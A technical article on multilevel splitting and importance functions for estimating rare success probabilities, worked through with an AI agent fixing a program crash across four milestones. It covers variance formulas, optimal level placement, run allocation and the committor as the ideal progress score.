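# Importance functions and level placement in multilevel splitting, and their use for AI agent task progress

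## How multilevel splitting estimates a small success probability

Multilevel splitting is a simulation method for estimating the probability of a very rare event. The experimenter stops the runs of a random process at intermediate stages of progress, drops those that failed to get that far, copies those that did, and lets the copies continue independently. The estimate is the product of the fractions of runs that passed each stage. Kahn and Harris described the idea in 1951 for particles crossing a nuclear shield and credited it to von Neumann (Hodgson, Johansen and Pollock, *Unbiased Simulation of Rare Events in Continuous Time*, 2021). *Splitting for Rare-Event Simulation* (L'Ecuyer, Demers and Tuffin, 2006) lists later applications, including packet losses in telecommunication networks and near-collisions between aircraft.

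### Why counting successes fails

Suppose an AI agent, a language model that works on a task by issuing commands and reading the results, succeeds at some task about once in 10,000 attempts. Naive Monte Carlo, the obvious way to estimate this rate, runs the whole task N times and reports the fraction of successes. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) treats each task as having a true success probability for the agent under test, and points out that a pass rate alone does not show how precisely it estimates that probability.

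For rare successes the precision is very bad. The usual measure is the relative variance, the variance of the estimate divided by the square of the true probability p. A single run succeeds with probability p, so the fraction of successes in N runs has variance p(1-p)/N, and dividing by p² gives

(1-p)/(Np), or roughly 1/(Np) when p is small.

With p = 1/10,000 and N = 4,000, the relative variance is about 2.5, so the standard error is about 158% of the true value. About two thirds of such batches contain no successes and give an estimate of zero. A batch with exactly one success gives 1/4,000, which is 2.5 times the true value. No estimate between zero and 1/4,000 is possible. Reducing the standard error to 10% of the true value would take about a million runs.

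The number of runs needed grows in proportion to the event's rarity. *A Preliminary Study of Optimal Splitting for Rare-Event Simulation* (Shortle and Chen, 2008) calculates that a simulator completing 10,000 runs per second would take about a day to produce one occurrence of a one-in-a-billion event. Agent runs take far longer than that simulator's runs.

### A software task with four milestones

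Consider a plain software task. An agent receives the source code of a small program together with a user's report of a crash, and it may issue at most 200 commands. The evaluator picks four milestones, subtasks that mark partial progress:

1. The program builds from source.
2. The agent submits a test that reproduces the crash in the unmodified program.
3. The agent's modified program passes that test.
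4. The modified program passes a hidden suite of further tests.

The task counts as solved only if a run passes all four milestones in this order, so a run can't succeed by skipping one, as it can in many real tasks. A run fails if it uses up its 200 commands before passing all four.

Write p_1 for the chance that a run passes the first milestone, and p_k for the chance that a run which has passed milestone k-1 goes on to pass milestone k. These are the conditional probabilities of the levels. Since a run can pass a milestone only after passing all the earlier ones, the overall success probability with m milestones is

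p = p_1 p_2 ... p_m.

This splitting identity is exact because it follows from the definition of conditional probability, and it does not require the stages to be independent. If each of the four conditional probabilities is 1/10, the product is 1/10,000. Equal values keep the arithmetic simple here, but equality also matters for the variance. The method replaces one very hard measurement, of an event with probability 1/10,000, with four easy measurements of events with probability 1/10.

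The *state* of a run is everything that affects what happens next: the conversation that the model reads, the files, the running processes, and the number of commands left. An *importance function* assigns each state a number for how far it has advanced towards the rare event. In the software task, the simplest importance function is the number of milestones passed, from 0 to 4. Another could also take the number of commands left into account. *Rare Event Simulation for non-Markovian repairable Fault Trees* (2019) gives two similar options for a coin-flipping example: the number of heads so far, and that number multiplied by the number of flips left. A *level*, or threshold, is a value of the importance function at which the evaluator stops runs and copies them. Here the levels are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and reaching level 4 is success.

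The *entry state* is the full state in which a run first reaches a level. Runs can enter the same level in very different condition. One run might arrive at level 2 after 30 commands, with a short test that isolates the fault; another might arrive after 170 commands, with a test that triggers the crash for reasons the agent has misunderstood. The quantity that separates them is the *committor*, the probability that the rare event will happen given the present state. Say it is 1.9% for the first run and 0.1% for the second. If the two kinds of entry are equally common, the average committor at level 2 is 1%, which agrees with p_3 p_4. The milestone count gives both runs a score of 2 even so. (The committor would itself be the best score, but anyone who could compute it for every state could compute it for the starting state, and that is p.)

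### The procedure

In the *fixed-effort* form of splitting, the evaluator starts the same number of runs, N, from every level, whatever number arrived there. The steps are these:

1. Start N runs from the beginning. Stop each one when it reaches level 1 or fails, and save the entry state of each run that arrives. If R_1 runs arrive, the estimate of p_1 is R_1/N.
2. Draw N starting states at random from the R_1 saved ones, with replacement, so that most states come up several times. Continue each copy independently until it reaches level 2 or fails. If R_2 copies arrive, the estimate of p_2 is R_2/N.
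3. Do the same from each later level. If no run arrives at some level, the estimate of p is zero and the procedure ends there.
4. Multiply the fractions.

If the evaluator starts N = 1,000 runs for each level of the software task, 96 might reach level 1, 108 level 2, 91 level 3 and 104 level 4. The estimated success probability is then 0.096 × 0.108 × 0.091 × 0.104, or about 0.000098. This takes 4,000 runs in all, as many as in the naive calculation above. If all the entry states at a level had the same chance of going further, the standard error would be about 19% of the true value, compared with 158% for the naive estimate. The error is larger when entry states differ as much as the two just described.

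That comparison includes only the number of starts, not the computation each one takes. A copy that starts at level 3 skips the work already done, but if it fails, it may still use all its remaining commands. Computation is a bigger problem in queueing models because, as L'Ecuyer and colleagues note, the simulation must follow a failing run all the way down to the bottom, which takes longer the higher the run started.

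Dividing the starts evenly among the saved states works slightly better than the random draw in step 2. With 96 saved states and 1,000 starts, the evaluator can start ten runs from every state and one more from each of 40 states picked at random. L'Ecuyer and colleagues show that this even allocation has a smaller variance than drawing with replacement, because it prevents some states from being used far more often than others by chance.

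*Fixed splitting*, the older form, splits each arrival into a set number of copies, c, so the number of runs at the next stage depends on how many arrived. The estimate is the number of final successes divided by N c^(m-1), the largest number of successes that the N original runs could have produced. The exponent is m-1 because successful runs don't need to be copied. With 1,000 original runs and ten copies at each of the three intermediate milestones, the divisor is a million, so 98 successes give an estimate of 0.000098.

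The number of copies, c, is hard to choose. Ten is right for the software task because on average one copy in ten reaches the next level, so the population stays near 1,000. With twenty copies, the expected number of runs would double at each stage, reaching 8,000 at the last one. With five, it would halve each time, and the experiment would end with about a dozen successes. Glasserman, Heidelberger and colleagues prove in *Multilevel Splitting for Estimating Rare Event Probabilities* that in the simplest setting the best number of copies is 1/p_k, which keeps the population steady. Choosing c correctly therefore requires rough knowledge of the probabilities that the experiment is meant to estimate.

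According to L'Ecuyer and colleagues, fixed splitting with ideal settings performs better than fixed effort as the event becomes ever rarer, but they usually prefer fixed effort because the ideal settings are unknown in real applications. In *On the importance function in splitting simulation*, Garvels, van Ommeren and Kroese agree that fixed effort is much less sensitive to the choice of parameters, but they use fixed splitting in their own experiments because they lack the memory for fixed effort. Fixed effort requires every run at a level to finish before any copying begins, so all the entry states must be stored at once. Fixed splitting can follow one run and its copies to the end before starting the next, so it needs to store only about one state per level at any moment. The difference could matter a good deal for agents, because an agent's state may be a disk image, whereas a queue's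 state is a handful of numbers.

### Why the estimate is right on average

An estimate is unbiased if its average over many repetitions of the whole procedure equals p. With levels fixed in advance, the splitting estimate is unbiased for any importance function, provided that every success passes every level and the copies continue from the full saved state under the same agent.

This is not obvious, because the stages are not independent. A batch that happens to save many good entry states at level 2 will tend to have a high fraction at level 3. The argument uses a running value, defined at each level as the product of the fractions so far times the average committor of the saved entry states. At the start there are no fractions yet and the committor is p, so the running value is p.

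A copy continued from a saved state with committor q eventually succeeds with probability q, and it must pass the next level to do so. So q equals the probability that the copy reaches the next level, multiplied by the average committor of the states in which it would arrive there. Averaged over all N copies, the expected value of (fraction arriving) × (average committor of the new entry states) equals the average committor of the old ones. The running value, which is the product of the fractions so far and the average committor of the current entry states, therefore has the same expected value at every level. At the last level every saved run has succeeded and the committor is 1, so the running value is the estimate itself, and its mean is p.

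L'Ecuyer and colleagues give a shorter proof by induction. Hodgson and colleagues credit the rigorous version, which covers both fixed effort and fixed splitting, to Amrein and Künsch (2011), who found and repaired a problem in an earlier argument by Garvels. Dean and Dupuis's *Splitting for Rare Event Simulation* (2007) shows that when each copy carries a weight, the estimate is unbiased if and only if the weights of the copies made at a split add up to 1 on average. This condition does not involve the importance function. *Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms* (Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues, 2015) proves a similar result for splitting that sets its levels from the runs themselves, but only for careful implementations.

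Each condition is easy to break with an agent. Suppose the rules of the software task were looser, and one success in five came from a run that fixed the crash without submitting a test. Those runs would never reach level 2, so the procedure would not count them, and the estimate would be 20% too low on average, however many runs the evaluator used. An agent that passes two milestones with a single command does not cause this bias, because it enters both levels in the same state.

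Errors in copying are harder to notice. If the evaluator restores the files but gives the model a summary instead of the original conversation, the continuation is no longer one that the original run could have had. Changing the model version, instructions, tools or sampling settings between stages causes the same problem. The copies also need fresh random numbers, or they may all repeat the same continuation. Saving the full state of an agent and its environment can be difficult, because a conversation and a directory of files are easy to duplicate but a live database or a session on a remote service may not be.

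Some evaluations of dangerous capabilities avoid the problem by starting the agent at each milestone from a state the evaluators prepared by hand. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) places this practice in the family of multilevel splitting, but warns that prepared states may not resemble the ones an agent reaches by itself. The argument above does not apply to prepared states, because it requires entry states from actual runs.

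When both conditions hold, the score affects the variance of the estimate but not its mean. For example, if the software task cannot be solved in fewer than ten commands, "has issued ten commands" is a valid level. An evaluator who copied runs only at that level would get an unbiased estimate, but it would be hardly better than naive Monte Carlo. A single batch can be misleading even though the mean is correct. With a poor score, most batches can give estimates that are too low while a few give estimates that are far too high, a pattern that Garvels and colleagues call apparent bias.

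The evaluator therefore has two separate decisions to make. The first is which score to use, which determines which runs count as equally far along. The milestone count treats the run that has used 170 commands and the run that has used 30 as equal, but a score that included the remaining budget would not. The second is where to divide the score into levels. Keeping the milestone count but copying runs only at milestone 2 would turn four stages with a 1/10 chance each into two stages with a 1/100 chance each, without changing how the score ranks any two runs.

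## Variance theory for level placement

Simple algebra gives the best level positions if every run that enters a level has the same chance of reaching the next one, whatever its entry state. Glasserman and colleagues point out that this assumption holds for a Markov process, one whose future depends only on its present state, if the process can enter each level in only one state. A single queue that grows by one customer at a time can meet this condition. The results below are exact for such processes and a rough guide for others, which probably include agent runs.

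### The fixed-effort variance formula

Write n_k for the number of runs that the evaluator starts in stage k, that is, from level k-1, and let N now stand for the total over all m stages. If all entry states are equally promising, the number of arrivals R_k is a binomial count: n_k independent tries, each with probability p_k, whatever happened in the earlier stages. The fractions R_k/n_k are therefore independent of each other. (If no run reaches some level, the later fractions don't exist, but the estimate is zero whatever values one imagines for them.)

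Each fraction has mean p_k and variance p_k(1-p_k)/n_k. The mean of its square is the variance plus the squared mean, which equals

p_k² × (1 + (1-p_k)/(n_k p_k)).

For independent quantities, the mean square of the product is the product of the mean squares. Subtracting p² from it gives the variance of the estimate, and dividing by p² gives

relative variance = (1 + (1-p_1)/(n_1 p_1)) × ... × (1 + (1-p_m)/(n_m p_m)) - 1.

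Garvels and Kroese (1998), in *A Comparison of RESTART Implementations*, derive this formula and then simplify it. The term (1-p_k)/(n_k p_k) is just the relative variance of a naive estimate of p_k from n_k runs. When all these terms are small, their products with each other are negligible, and the relative variance is approximately their sum:

relative variance ≈ (1-p_1)/(n_1 p_1) + ... + (1-p_m)/(n_m p_m).

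With four levels, 1,000 runs from each, and a 1/10 chance of success at each level, every term is 0.009. The terms sum to 0.036 and the exact relative variance is 0.0365, so both give a relative standard error of about 19%.

The sum is accurate only if there are enough runs per level. For equal p_k and equal n_k, L'Ecuyer and colleagues require n_k to be much larger than (m-1)(1-p_k)/p_k, which is 27 for four levels with p_k = 1/10. A thousand runs per level easily meets this condition, but agent runs are expensive, and an evaluator might afford only 30 per level. With 30, the sum gives a standard error of 110%, while the exact formula gives 136%, and about one experiment in six ends with an estimate of zero. Splitting is still far better than naive Monte Carlo with the same 120 runs, which has a standard error of over 900%.

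For fixed splitting the sum is exact, with n_k replaced by the expected number of runs in stage k. With a constant number of runs per level, the sum grows in proportion to the number of levels, while the fixed-effort product grows exponentially. This is why fixed splitting with ideal settings outperforms fixed effort as the event becomes rarer. The difference stays small until there are many levels. In an example from L'Ecuyer and colleagues, the event has probability 10^-20 and there are 20 levels, each with a conditional probability of 1/10 and 1,000 runs. The sum is 0.18 and the product formula gives 0.196.

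### Equal conditional probabilities are best

Suppose the evaluator starts n runs from each of m levels. Moving a level makes one stage easier and its neighbour harder, because the product of the p_k must remain p. If two neighbouring stages each have probability 0.1, each contributes 9/n to the relative variance. Moving the level between them so that the probabilities become 0.5 and 0.02 reduces one contribution to 1/n but raises the other to 49/n.

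The general proof uses x_k = -ln p_k, which measures how hard stage k is. Since the probabilities multiply to p, the x_k add up to -ln p. Stage k contributes (e^(x_k) - 1)/n. This function of x_k is convex, so its average over several points is never less than its value at the average point. The total is therefore smallest when all the x_k are equal, which makes every conditional probability p^(1/m).

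Equal probabilities minimise the exact variance for any number of runs, because the logarithm of the exact product is a sum of terms ln(1 + (e^(x_k) - 1)/n), which are also convex in x_k.

The level probabilities only need to be roughly equal. For example, probabilities of 0.3, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.067 also multiply to 1/10,000. A run is six times as likely to pass the easiest level as the hardest, yet with 1,000 runs per level the standard error rises only from 19% to 21%. L'Ecuyer and colleagues note that on a numerical score such as queue length, equal probabilities typically require unequal distances between levels. An evaluator who spaces milestones evenly by the number of commands or the length of the work shouldn't expect equal probabilities between them.

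### How many levels to use

Adding levels makes each stage easier but leaves fewer runs for each. With equal probabilities and N/m runs per stage, the sum becomes

N × (relative variance) ≈ m²(p^(-1/m) - 1).

The left side is a convenient measure of efficiency because it doesn't depend on the size of the experiment. Glasserman and colleagues use a similar measure, variance multiplied by expected work, and note that comparing methods by it is equivalent to comparing their variances at a fixed budget. For now, work is the number of starts.

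If x = (-ln p)/m is the difficulty of each stage, the right side becomes (ln p)² × (e^x - 1)/x². Only the second factor depends on m, so the best m makes that factor's derivative zero. This happens when x = 2(1 - e^(-x)), which has the positive solution x ≈ 1.594. The best conditional probability is e^(-1.594), or about 0.20. It does not depend on p, so rarer events call for more levels, with the difficulty of each stage unchanged.

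Lagnoux (2005), in *Rare Event Simulation*, reached the same optimum for fixed splitting, where it corresponds to five copies of each arrival. Her table recommends five intermediate thresholds for a probability of 10^-4, which makes six stages. Direct calculation for p = 10^-4 agrees:

| Levels | Conditional probability | N × relative variance | Standard error for N = 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (naive) | 0.0001 | 9,999 | 158% |
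| 2 | 0.01 | 396 | 31% |
| 4 | 0.10 | 144 | 19% |
| 6 | 0.22 | 131 | 18% |
| 9 | 0.36 | 144 | 19% |
| 20 | 0.63 | 234 | 24% |

The variance changes very little near the optimal number of levels. Going from one level to two removes 96% of the variance, and any number from four to nine gives a variance within about 10% of the minimum. An evaluator with four milestones, each with a conditional probability of 1/10, would gain very little by looking for two more.

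Much of the literature gives a different optimum, e^(-2) or about 0.135, and hence -ln(p)/2 levels. Garvels and Kroese use the same derivation until the last step, where they replace p^(-1/m) - 1 with p^(-1/m) because p is small. Minimising m² p^(-1/m) then gives x = 2 instead of 1.594. L'Ecuyer and colleagues drop the same term. The replacement is accurate only when p^(1/m) is small, but at the optimum p^(1/m) is about 0.2 however small p becomes. The mistake is harmless in practice, because using 0.135 instead of 0.20 raises the variance by only about 3%. However, the approximate formula overstates the variance at 0.135 by about 16%.

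With the best number of levels, N times the relative variance is about 1.54 (ln p)². A standard error of 10% therefore takes about 13,000 starts for p = 10^-4, compared with a million naive runs. For p = 10^-9, it takes about 66,000 starts, compared with 100 billion naive runs.

### A bad milestone sequence

Now suppose the evaluator of the software task picks four other milestones: the agent opens the crash report, lists the source files, starts a build, and solves the task. The first three are easy, and 90% of the runs that reach each of these stages pass it. The overall success probability is still 1/10,000, so the last conditional probability is 0.0001/0.729, or about 0.000137.

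With 1,000 runs per level, the three easy stages together contribute about 0.0003 to the relative variance, and the last stage contributes 7.29. The standard error is about 270% of the true value, compared with 19% for four levels that each have a success probability of 1/10. In 87% of such experiments, no run solves the task and the estimate is zero. An experiment with exactly one success gives an estimate about seven times too high.

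This is also worse than naive Monte Carlo, which has a standard error of 158% with the same 4,000 runs. The reason is that 4,000 naive runs would deliver about 2,900 attempts at the hard stage, since 73% of them pass all three easy milestones. The splitting experiment makes only 1,000 attempts at it, having spent 3,000 starts on measuring probabilities that the evaluator could have guessed. (The comparison is by number of starts. A naive run is longer than a run that stops at an early milestone, so the gap in computation is smaller.)

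Nothing about the number of milestones would reveal the problem. Both sequences have four, and both multiply to the same p.

### Allocating runs when the milestones are fixed

An evaluator often can't move the milestones, because someone else designed the task or because only a few subtasks are easy to check automatically. The evaluator can then adjust only the number of runs per level.

Let c_k be the average cost of one run in stage k. One extra run there reduces the sum of the variance terms by about (1-p_k)/(p_k n_k²). At the best allocation this reduction per unit of cost must be the same in every stage, since otherwise the evaluator could gain by moving some of the budget from one stage to another. It follows that

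n_k should be proportional to √((1-p_k)/(p_k c_k)).

Garvels and Kroese derive this rule for runs that take equal computational effort, and Lagnoux derives the corresponding numbers of copies, taking the effort of each run into account. Shortle and Chen give a version for small probabilities, in which n_k is proportional to 1/√(p_k c_k), so stages with smaller p_k receive more runs. With a total computing budget C, the smallest achievable relative variance is approximately (Σ_k √(c_k(1-p_k)/p_k))²/C.

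In the bad sequence with equal costs, the rule assigns about 15 of the 4,000 runs to each easy stage and the remaining 3,954 to the last one. The standard error falls from 270% to about 137%, slightly better than the naive 158%. No allocation can do much better, because even if the evaluator knew the three easy probabilities exactly and used all 4,000 runs on the last stage, the error would be 135%.

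Dividing the hard stage would help. If the evaluator could find three more milestones that split it into four stages, each with a probability of about 0.108, the best allocation of the same 4,000 runs would have a standard error of about 20%. The easy milestones could stay, since they would use only about 8% of the runs under that allocation. If the hard stage is left undivided, no allocation of the runs gives a usable estimate.

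The rule makes little difference when milestones are mildly uneven. For the sequence 0.3, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.067, it reduces the standard error from 21% to 20%.

Garvels and Kroese choose the allocation first and then the levels, and again arrive at equal probabilities by setting derivatives to zero, which doesn't guarantee a minimum. The second derivative shows that, once the allocation adjusts to the levels, equal probabilities are a minimum only if they are below 1/2. Above 1/2, merging levels lowers the variance. For example, N times the relative variance is 1 for two levels at 0.8, but 0.56 for a single level at 0.64. Probabilities near the optimum of 0.20 are well below 1/2, so this problem doesn't arise there.

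The rule also requires the conditional probabilities, which the evaluator doesn't know in advance. Lagnoux-Renaudie (2009), in *A Two-Step Branching Splitting Model Under Cost Constraint for Rare Event Analysis*, proposes a pilot phase for fixed splitting. The pilot runs use arbitrary numbers of copies to estimate the p_k, and those estimates are then used to choose the numbers of copies for the remaining runs. She proves that the pilot should grow in proportion to N^(2/3), where N in her paper is the number of original runs. A larger pilot reduces errors in the estimated probabilities but leaves more runs with poor settings, and a pilot of that size balances these two losses.

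A short pilot can easily record no successes at a hard level. Lagnoux-Renaudie assumes that all the probabilities lie in a known interval and moves any estimate outside it to the nearest end. Because the allocation rule uses a square root, errors in the estimated probabilities have less effect on the allocation. Suppose a pilot for the bad sequence found no successes in the last stage, and the evaluator entered 0.001 as its probability, about seven times too high. The rule would still assign more than 3,870 of the 4,000 runs to that stage, and the standard error would remain close to its minimum. In fixed effort, leaving the pilot runs out of the final estimate also keeps it unbiased, because the allocation is then set before the main runs begin.

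### When runs have different costs

In the software task, runs that start in later stages are usually shorter. Suppose the average costs of a run in the four stages are in the ratio 4:3:2:1 and all four conditional probabilities are 1/10. The rule then assigns twice as many runs to the last stage as to the first. This lowers the variance by only about 6% compared with an equal allocation at the same total cost, so an evaluator could reasonably ignore cost differences of this size.

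Late runs may still take a lot of computing time, however, because a language model has to process the whole conversation so far at every command. Suppose the computing time for each command is proportional to the number of commands before it. A copy that starts at command 100 and runs to command 200 then executes half the commands of a full run but takes three quarters of the computing time. Reusing stored computation for the earlier part of the conversation would reduce this time. The evaluator should therefore measure c_k in money or computing time, not in commands.

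In queueing models, runs at later levels often take more computation. Glasserman and colleagues consider the case where the work per run increases in proportion to the level. They find that keeping the number of runs steady from level to level is still the best policy for very rare events, because the extra work grows only in proportion to the number of levels, while making the wrong number of copies causes the variance or the total work to grow exponentially.

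Costs can change the best positions of the levels as well as the allocation. Lagnoux's result that all the p_k should be equal assumes that the cost of a run depends only on how hard the next level is to reach, not on which level the run starts from. If some stages cost more than others of the same difficulty, the levels should be placed so that the more expensive stages are easier. For small probabilities and fixed stage costs, the best p_k is roughly proportional to c_k.

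Even under Lagnoux's assumption, the best conditional probability is 0.20 only if a run takes the same amount of computation regardless of the distance to the next level. If the computation is proportional to 1/p_k, so that harder stages take longer, she finds that the best probability rises to about 0.52, with two copies of each run that reaches a level. She also analyses a random walk that moves up or down one step at a time and fails as soon as it drops below its starting point. The expected number of steps in a stage is then 1/p_k - 1, which approaches zero as the levels move closer together. For this walk, adding levels always helps, so no finite number is best.

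### Why very many levels cost little

In the table above, 20 levels are clearly worse than six, but only because the calculation counts a full run for every start. With 20 levels, 63% of the runs that start from one level reach the next. These survivors can continue from their saved states, so the evaluator only has to replace the failed runs with copies of survivors. A survivor that continues has the same chance of passing the next level as a fresh copy of it would, so the variance formula doesn't change.

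If the population has n runs, each intermediate level now requires about n(1-p_k) new runs instead of n. Counted this way, N times the relative variance for p = 10^-4 is 133 with four levels, 108 with six, and 94 with either 20 or 100. Counting every start would have given 965 with 100 levels, so nearly all of the apparent penalty for having many levels comes from repeatedly counting runs that were going to continue anyway.

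The variance never increases when the evaluator adds a level and keeps n the same. Since e^x - 1 is at least x, each stage contributes at least x_k/n, and the whole sequence contributes at least (-ln p)/n. The variance approaches this floor as the evaluator adds more, closely spaced levels. For p = 10^-4 and a population of 1,000, the floor corresponds to a standard error of about 9.6%. *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2014) also finds a lower bound on the relative variance of multilevel splitting, which it calls incompressible. In the limit, runs fail one at a time and the evaluator replaces each as it fails. *Fluctuations of Rare Event Simulation with Monte Carlo Splitting* (2022) identifies this limit with the "last particle" form of adaptive multilevel splitting, in which the runs' scores set the levels.

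In practice, the evaluator must pause the runs and save their states at each level, which can take a lot of resources for agents. The progress score must also have as many distinct values as there are levels. Four milestones provide only four levels, so an evaluator who wants 20 or 100 needs a much finer score.

### When entry states differ

When some entry states are more promising than others, the fractions are not independent and the variance formula no longer holds. This also invalidates the proof that equal probabilities are best, the optimum of 0.20, and the result that closely spaced levels can reach the floor of (-ln p)/n. L'Ecuyer and colleagues warn that aiming for e^(-2) at every level may then not be optimal. Garvels and Kroese still think it reasonable to choose the settings as if the runs were independent, and say that their numerical experiments support this.

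The allocation rule is the riskiest result to apply to agents. In the bad sequence it assigns only 15 runs to each easy stage, so all 3,954 attempts at the hard stage start from about 14 entry states. If the agent's chance of solving the task depends heavily on how it passed the easy milestones, those attempts provide much less information than the same number of independent ones would. An evaluator who suspects this should start far more early runs than the rule assigns. A hundred runs in each easy stage would use only 300 of the 4,000 starts, and if the entry states were equally promising, the standard error would still be about 140%.

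## Variance theory for the importance function

The importance function determines which states share a level, and therefore how much the entry states at that level differ. If a level mixes states that have a good chance of reaching the target event with states that have almost none, the estimate has an extra source of variance that making more copies doesn't remove.

### Two sources of variance at a level

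Suppose a task has a single intermediate level, R runs have reached it, and the evaluator runs c copies from each entry state to the end. The committor q of an entry state has mean p_2 and variance V over all possible entry states.

The fraction of successes among the c copies of one entry state averages q, and chance gives this fraction a variance of q(1-q)/c. Since q itself differs from one entry state to the next, there is a further variance of V. Averaging over R independent entry states divides both by R:

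variance of the estimate of p_2 = (average of q(1-q))/(Rc) + V/R.

Garvels and Kroese derive this formula in a slightly different form. The term with Rc comes from chance in whether copies advance, and more copies reduce it. The term V/R comes from chance in which entry states happened to arrive. It doesn't contain c, so the evaluator can reduce it only by collecting more entry states or by finding a score that makes V smaller. (Drawing the starting states at random, instead of dividing the copies evenly, adds a little less than V/(Rc), which also shrinks as the copies increase.)

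In the software task, half of the entry states at level 2 had a committor of 1.9% and half had 0.1%. Suppose 100 runs have reached level 2 and the evaluator runs copies of each to the end. With ten copies of each, the standard error of the estimated 1% is 33% of the true value, close to the 31% given by the formula for identical entry states. With 1,000 copies of each, that formula gives 3%, but the true error is 9.5%, and more copies cannot reduce it below 9%. The nineteenfold difference between entry states therefore matters little until the number of copies per state is large.

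The same reasoning extends to several levels through the running value from the proof of unbiasedness. Each start in stage k contributes nothing if it fails. If it reaches level k, it contributes the committor of the state in which it arrives, so its contribution varies more when those committors vary. Let v_k be the variance of the committor across the entry states at level k, divided by the square of its mean. With fixed effort, random draws and enough runs,

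relative variance ≈ (1-p_1+v_1)/(n_1 p_1) + ... + (1-p_m+v_m)/(n_m p_m).

Setting every v_k to zero gives the sum for identical entry states. The expected number of arrivals at level k is n_k p_k, so each level adds v_k divided by that number. At the last level v_k is zero, because every run that reaches it has succeeded. If a run takes the same amount of computation in every stage, n_k should now be proportional to √((1-p_k+v_k)/p_k). This puts more runs in the stages leading to levels with very mixed entry states.

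### A milestone with dead ends

Suppose a run reaches a milestone with probability 0.1. In 99% of the entry states, the agent has already made success impossible, for example by deleting a file it will need later. A run from any of the other entry states succeeds with probability 0.5. A run that reaches the milestone therefore succeeds with probability 0.005, and the overall success probability is 0.0005.

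The evaluator starts 1,000 runs, about 100 of which reach the milestone, and then starts 100,000 copies from those, about 1,000 from each. Under the formula for identical entry states, the first stage adds 0.009 to the squared relative error and the second adds 0.002, which gives a relative standard error of about 10%. But v_1 is 99 here, and dividing it by the 100 entry states adds another 0.99, so the true relative standard error is about 100%.

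Of the 1,000 original runs, an average of one reaches the milestone in a viable state. In 37% of repetitions none do, and the estimate is zero. In another 37% one does, and the estimate is close to the true value of 0.0005. In the remaining 26% two or more do, and the estimate is at least about twice the true value. Increasing the number of copies to ten million would barely change these results.

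Naive Monte Carlo with 1,000 runs would have an error of 141%, so the 100,000 copies reduced the error only to 100%. If the evaluator had used all 101,000 starts for naive runs, the error would have been 14%. Even the best division of the 101,000 starts between the two stages reduces the error only to about 13%.

An evaluator who could recognise dead ends on arrival would avoid wasting copies on them, but wouldn't get any more viable states. Getting more would require earlier levels that favour runs heading towards a viable state. If runs approached success gradually enough to allow four levels with equal conditional probabilities and identical entry states, the same 101,000 starts would give an error of about 3%.

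An evaluator who gets an estimate of zero can at least suspect that something is wrong, but a small change to the example removes that clue. If the other 99% of entry states succeed with probability 1/2,000 instead of never, the true success probability becomes about 0.00055. In the 37% of repetitions where no good entry state is reached, the 100,000 copies still produce about 50 successes. The evaluator would then report roughly 0.00005, about one-eleventh of the true value, with a standard error of 17%.

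The evaluator should record which entry state each success descends from. If 500 successes all descend from one entry state out of 100, the estimate depends on a single lucky arrival. This check can't detect good entry states that no run reached, so the evaluator should also repeat the whole experiment. Bréhier and colleagues recommend comparing estimates made with different importance functions. These estimates are all unbiased, so if their confidence intervals don't overlap, at least one of them probably needs more repetitions.

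### Why the committor is the best score

Garvels and colleagues illustrate the choice of importance function with a process that can cross a level in either of two regions. It often crosses in region C, from which it may never reach the target, and seldom in region D, from which it has a good chance of reaching it. Copying every run that crosses therefore produces mostly copies in C. They suggest redrawing the level so that a larger share of crossings occur in D.

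Their general result starts from the variance formula for a single intermediate level. If R, c and p_2 stay fixed, the variance depends on the score only through V, and it is smallest when V is zero, which happens when every entry state has the same chance of success. They then show by induction that, for any number of stages, the chance of reaching each later level, including the last, should not depend on the entry state. All entry states of a given level then have the same committor. The stages also become independent, so the earlier results on equal conditional probabilities and the number of levels apply again.

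The committor satisfies this rule, and so does any increasing function of it. Splitting uses the score only to decide when a run crosses a level. If the evaluator replaces the committor with its logarithm or square root and moves the levels to match, every run crosses the corresponding levels at the same moments.

A logarithm is convenient because it turns multiplication into equal steps. For the software task, with p = 1/10,000 and four levels, a suitable score is

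4 + log10(committor).

The score is 0 at the start and 4 at success, and each whole number in between is a level with conditional probability 1/10. The milestone count would agree with this score at every level if all runs reaching milestone k had a committor of 10^(k-4). The run that reaches milestone 2 with a committor of 1.9% has a score of 2.3. The run that reaches it with a committor of 0.1% has a score of 1.0, so it is no further along than an average run that has just reached milestone 1.

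A perfect score may still leave some variance. L'Ecuyer and colleagues point out that the optimal levels are based on the assumption that a run enters each level at exactly that level's committor value, which rarely happens in practice. An agent that opens the right file might go from a committor of 0.1% to 5% in one command, so it crosses the 1% level at 5%, while another run crosses the same level at 1.1%. At the extreme, a single command leads to either a viable state or a dead end, and no score can divide that step into easier ones.

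### The best and worst possible variance

In *On the Asymptotic Normality of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting*, Cérou, Delyon and colleagues (2018) show how much the choice of score can matter overall in the limit of very closely spaced levels, where the evaluator keeps N runs going and replaces the least advanced one at each step.

Let x be minus the logarithm of the probability of getting as far as a given score. It measures the difficulty covered so far, and it goes from 0 at the start to -ln p at success. Let v(x) be the relative variance of the committor among the states in which runs enter that score. For large N, their result is equivalent to

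N × (relative variance) ≈ the integral of 1 + 2v(x), for x from 0 to -ln p.

If the score is the committor, v is zero everywhere and the integral is -ln p. The variance of the estimate is then -p² ln p/N, the smallest possible for any score. For p = 10^-4 and N = 1,000, the standard error is about 9.6% of p. The error approaches this same minimum as the number of levels grows when entry states are identical.

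The variance is largest when every entry state has a committor of 0 or 1, meaning the outcome is already settled at entry but the score doesn't reflect it. Cérou and colleagues prove that the variance is at most 2p(1-p)/N, which is twice the variance of N naive runs. With the same p and N, the standard error is at most about 447%, compared with 316% for 1,000 naive runs. The worst score gives about 2,200 times the variance of the best.

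The factor of two comes from two sources of variance that are nearly equal. Suppose an agent's first few commands determine whether it will succeed. The N runs then contain about Np future successes, and random variation in that number produces the same variance as naive Monte Carlo. As the other runs fail, the evaluator replaces them with copies of randomly chosen survivors. Some future successes get many copies and others get few, which adds nearly as much variance again.

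The bound is for equal population sizes, but the procedure also starts replacement runs. Cérou and colleagues show that it makes about -N ln p replacements, or 9,200 in this example, which brings the total to about 10,200 runs. Naive Monte Carlo with that many runs would have a standard error of 99%, so the worst score gives an error about 4.5 times as large. The ratio would be smaller at equal computation, because each replacement copies part of an existing run instead of simulating it again.

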